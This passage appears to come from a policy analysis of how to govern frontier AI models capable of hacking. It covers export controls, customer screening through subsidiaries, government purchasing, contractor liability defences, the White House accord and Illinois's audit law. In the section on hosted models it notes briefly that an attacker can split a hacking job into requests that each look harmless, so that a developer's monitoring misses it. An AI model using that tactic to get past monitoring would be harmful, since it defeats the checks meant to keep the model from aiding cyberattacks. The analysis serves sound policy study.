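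In August the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to clear up confusion about frontier models, but it kept the resulting rulebook private, which annoyed smaller developers (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A company that has not seen the criteria cannot show that officials misapplied them. A Democrat and a Republican in Congress have proposed a more open approach, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow or shut down a system capable of catastrophic harm (National Law Review, 2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*).

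The most likely way for licensing to fail is for the licensor to start trading permissions for other things. Israel's law almost encourages this by listing foreign relations among its purposes. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how American chip controls have already moved the same way. The Commerce Department justified dropping the AI Diffusion Rule by citing the burden on industry and the damage to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to selected Chinese customers under a revenue-sharing arrangement. Officials did not have to show that the danger had shrunk, because nobody had defined it precisely. If an ally builds its cyber defences on an American model, its access could likewise become a bargaining point in a trade dispute.

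### Whether export-style controls suit AI

Gupta and Reddie also think the controls rely on the wrong measure. American rules have often identified dangerous models by the computation used to train them, commonly with a threshold of 10^26 operations, because agencies can count computation. But Ukraine's army uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on modest hardware. A model trained on Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, finds radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. None of these models comes near the threshold. Chinese developers have also trained strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that the export rules allowed.

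They would instead define weaponization by someone's intent to cause harm or by a system's "objective immediate capability" to do so, whatever the system's size. They give generating zero-day exploits as one example of such a capability. Mythos 5 would probably qualify regardless of what Anthropic meant it for, so the definition supports Commerce's concern in June more than it supports the critics. The objection to counting computation applies more to the new audit laws, discussed below, than to the June order, which concerned what two models could do.

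The June order also met practical objections, because it cut off harmless users along with dangerous ones and may not have concerned an export at all. Supporters of control can answer that a hosted model is easier to police than exported software. After NSO installed a Pegasus system, Israeli officials depended largely on the company's reports and the client's promises. A developer that hosts its model receives every request, can refuse one kind of task while allowing the rest, and can close an account at once. Control can therefore depend on what customers do as well as who they are, which is how Fable 5's classifiers already worked.

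Still, policing use is hard even when the developer hosts the model, as Alibaba's alleged distillation of Claude suggests. An attacker can also split a hacking job into requests that each look harmless. Above all, the argument does not apply to published weights or models that clients run themselves.

Karpf proposes that once a customer has a system, each operation should require cryptographic keys from both the customer and an independent trustee, and that someone should be able to deactivate the system if the customer breaks the rules. These are sensible conditions for selling spyware to a foreign police force, but the US military would almost certainly reject them, since Pentagon officials justified excluding Anthropic partly by the risk that it might disable Claude during an operation.

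### Checks on customers and their owners

American blacklists and sanctions disrupted Intellexa for a few months and gave some of its managers a reason to leave. The measures named particular companies and people, but the group could add companies and move its business between them. The Atlantic Council argued in July 2026 that controls on AI have the same weakness, and the Singapore case shows where each check fails.

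Suppose a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba opens a business account with an American AI developer. The developer looks for the subsidiary on the Pentagon's list of firms that probably have ties to China's military and finds only the parent. It also checks the country, and Singapore is not restricted. Export law does not extend the parent's status to the subsidiary for AI services, so the sale is legal. Staff at the parent company in China could then use the model through the subsidiary's account, and the developer would see only a customer in Singapore.

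The Atlantic Council recommends "know your vendor" checks and disclosure of real owners along the whole chain of AI resellers and business customers. It suggests starting with Commerce's Affiliates Rule, which extends export restrictions to companies at least half owned by companies already on a restricted list. Commerce issued the rule in September 2025 and suspended it for a year that November as part of a trade truce with China, another example of a control being traded in negotiations.

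Even in full force, the rule would not cover the Singapore subsidiary, because it relies on lists that restrict exports and the Pentagon's list is not one of them. Commerce would have to list the parent as well and establish that using a model remotely counts as an export. The parent could then avoid the rule by cutting its stake to 49 per cent. Ownership disclosure is still worth having, because a developer that knows about the 49 per cent stake can refuse the customer even if the law does not require it to.

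Another proposal is to track individuals, such as company officers and controlling owners, because spyware founders and staff often reappear at new firms. This suits the spyware trade because it is small. The first edition of the Mythical Beasts study named 179 people. It suits a Chinese technology group less well, because the group has far more managers and most of them have nothing to do with hacking. The Atlantic Council also wants the Treasury to extend its screening of American investment abroad from semiconductors to offensive AI, and it urges Washington to involve allies, since rules that bind only American developers achieve little if Chinese ones can supply the same capability. The Pall Mall Process offers a forum, though its code on intrusion tools is voluntary.

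For now, the American government mostly leaves these decisions to the developers, whose policies differ, so a buyer that one company turns away can try another. Google permits use of its services in Singapore and Hong Kong but bans distillation. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its terms. Anthropic also limits access in China and Hong Kong, and has reportedly acted against distillation through Singapore subsidiaries.

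Developers are stricter with their best hacking models. Mythos and, at first, GPT-5.6 went only to small groups of partners. These programmes resemble licences issued to named customers, except that the developer grants permission. They are the most workable form of customer check because there are few partners and the developer can see how each one uses the model.

Programs that limit access to approved partners have two weak points. First, the developer chooses the partners and has a commercial interest in the choice, while the people left out include defenders who need the same tools, as OpenAI complained. Second, a partner's own staff could steal or misuse the tools. Peter Williams passed every check that Trenchant and its government customers applied, then sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker. An employee of an approved partner could use a model to probe someone else's software,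 and the requests would look much like legitimate testing. To tell them apart, the developer would need to know which systems each partner is entitled to test, which few customers would want to disclose in full.

### Government purchasing rules

A large customer can demand more than a regulator. The security industry's code of conduct got much of its force because the State Department required bidders to join the code's association. The 2023 executive order on spyware likewise rewarded vendors that dropped abusive clients. But each agency judged its own purchases in private, and ICE resumed its contract with Paragon without publishing its reasons.

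The government could use its AI purchasing in opposite ways. The Pentagon has excluded Anthropic for refusing its "any lawful use" clause. OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework with a "procurement gate", presumably a requirement that developers meet safety conditions before they can sell to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the gate, along with the proposed audits and risk evaluations, depends on prerequisites the blueprint does not state. For example, a buyer cannot choose the safer of two models without a settled way to compare them.

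Purchasing rules impose the buyer's preferences on suppliers, and Avant's account of customer pressure assumes a buyer who wants restraint. The most likely failure is a buyer who doesn't, which has already happened once. Congress could limit the damage by confining the 2018 supply-chain law to hostile or deceptive conduct, as Judge Henderson read it in her dissent. The Pentagon could then still buy from someone else, but could not label a supplier a security risk for openly insisting on terms.

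Private customers may matter more because they bring in far more of a developer's revenue. The National Law Review advises companies buying AI services to negotiate for audit summaries, transparency reports and prompt notice of incidents. But these buyers will mainly protect themselves, and they have little reason to ask how a model affects people in a foreign war.

### Liability and the contractor defences

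Lawsuits have been better at uncovering facts than at compensating victims. WhatsApp's case against NSO produced evidence of how the company installed Pegasus, while the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs lost the damages they had won from CACI. Whether the defences used in such cases would protect an AI developer depends on what went wrong.

Suppose an army uses a targeting system built on a commercial model, the system mistakes a bus full of civilians for a troop carrier, and relatives of the dead sue the developer in the United States. Under *Boyle*, the developer would have to show that the government approved precise specifications for the design. This is difficult for a general-purpose model, because the developer chose the data and training long before the army bought it. The developer would have a better chance if it had trained a version to military specifications. *Boyle* also requires the developer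 to disclose known dangers. Anthropic's warning to the Pentagon about Claude's reliability would help it meet that requirement, while a developer that withheld such a warning to win a contract could lose the defence.

The *Yearsley* defence requires an instruction. A clause allowing "any lawful use" only gives permission, so it would probably not be enough by itself, and the developer would want an order for the particular use. If commanders approved a strike, a court might well find that the claim intrudes on military decisions. But if the system attacked something outside its instructions, a state-law claim could go ahead under *Hencely*. The defences are therefore weakest when a system exceeds its instructions, which is also the kind of accident developers are most able to prevent.

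Few victims may get far enough in court to test any of this. The *Cisco* ruling left foreigners injured abroad with few routes into an American court, and much of the evidence would be classified. A company whose servers an AI agent has attacked is much better placed to sue, as WhatsApp was, because it has its own records and does not have to prove anything about a war. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI over the July break-in, OpenAI would have no government client's orders to cite.

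The Trump administration's new Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several of these companies for unfair or deceptive practices. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for new rules that keep out competitors. Illinois took a narrower approach to liability when it regulated frontier developers. Schweikert's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* (2026) reports that lawmakers added an amendment clarifying that the law gives private citizens no right to sue.

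### Voluntary codes and binding audits

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, and an internal team will check that the monitoring works. An external auditor will assess the controls, and an independent board committee will receive the reports. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

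The table compares the accord with the security industry's code of conduct and with the Illinois law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July.

| | Security industry's code | White House accord | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | About 700 firms had signed by 2013, but fewer than 150 joined the association at its start | Six companies | Developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and earn over $500 million a year |
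| Who sets the standards | Companies, governments and civil society groups | The signatories | The state, with accepted auditing standards |
| Outside checks | Certification, monitoring and a complaints procedure | An auditor hired by each company | An independent audit every year from 2028, with a redacted report made public |
| Sanctions | Suspension or expulsion | None | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

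The accord's audits are weaker than they sound. This is a bigger problem than its small membership, since the six signatories include most of the leading American developers. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct the audits or what independence means. An auditing firm could review controls it had helped design, or agree to leave out the biggest risks. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but she is right about the gap. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no single testing method.

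The companies have promised to meet regularly to set standards, which creates an antitrust risk, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The accord leaves the standards to competitors, whereas the security industry's code gave governments and civil society groups seats on its association's board.

On 3 December the White House announced deadlines for signatories of the AI accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The signatories agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, but they will only "aim" to have their board committees meet by the January date. When similar deadlines passed in the security industry, the industry's association could at least suspend a member.

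Competition also puts pressure on voluntary promises. Sofi (2026), in *The World Has Arms Control Regimes*, notes that in February Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate, arguing that such pledges do not work unless competitors make them too. Sofi adds that Anthropic and OpenAI are hiring specialists to test whether their models could help someone make chemical weapons. These specialists answer to the companies, and the treaty organisation that polices chemical weapons cannot demand their results. Sofi would require developers to submit such evaluations to an outside body with the expertise to judge them. For the gravest risks, this would be more useful than a general audit, though it would expose dangerous details to more people.

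Illinois has turned some of these promises into legal duties. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a large developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed version, addresses several of Desai's concerns. It bars the auditor and developer from holding financial interests in each other, prohibits fees that depend on the result, and requires that the auditor see unredacted material. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

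OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House 110 to 0. TechNet, an industry group, objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. The objection is reasonable for the first few years, because auditors can check whether a developer followed its own plan more easily than whether the plan was good. In October, California passed laws creating a process to validate AI auditors, which may help.

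The penalties are small for companies of this size. At the $65 billion a year in revenue that Reuters reported, Anthropic takes in $3 million in less than half an hour. The published audit report is probably the stronger incentive, since customers and investors can read it.

Congress may override or reinforce the state laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would require independent audits nationally but originally barred states from adding their own. On 19 November one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a summary of a revised version that would preserve stricter state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which improves the chances of that version.

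These audits probably won't examine military use closely. The engrossed Illinois bill excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. An auditor would therefore check how a developer guards against criminals using its model for cyberattacks, but could disregard the risks of a lawful Pentagon operation, even though Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about lawful uses.
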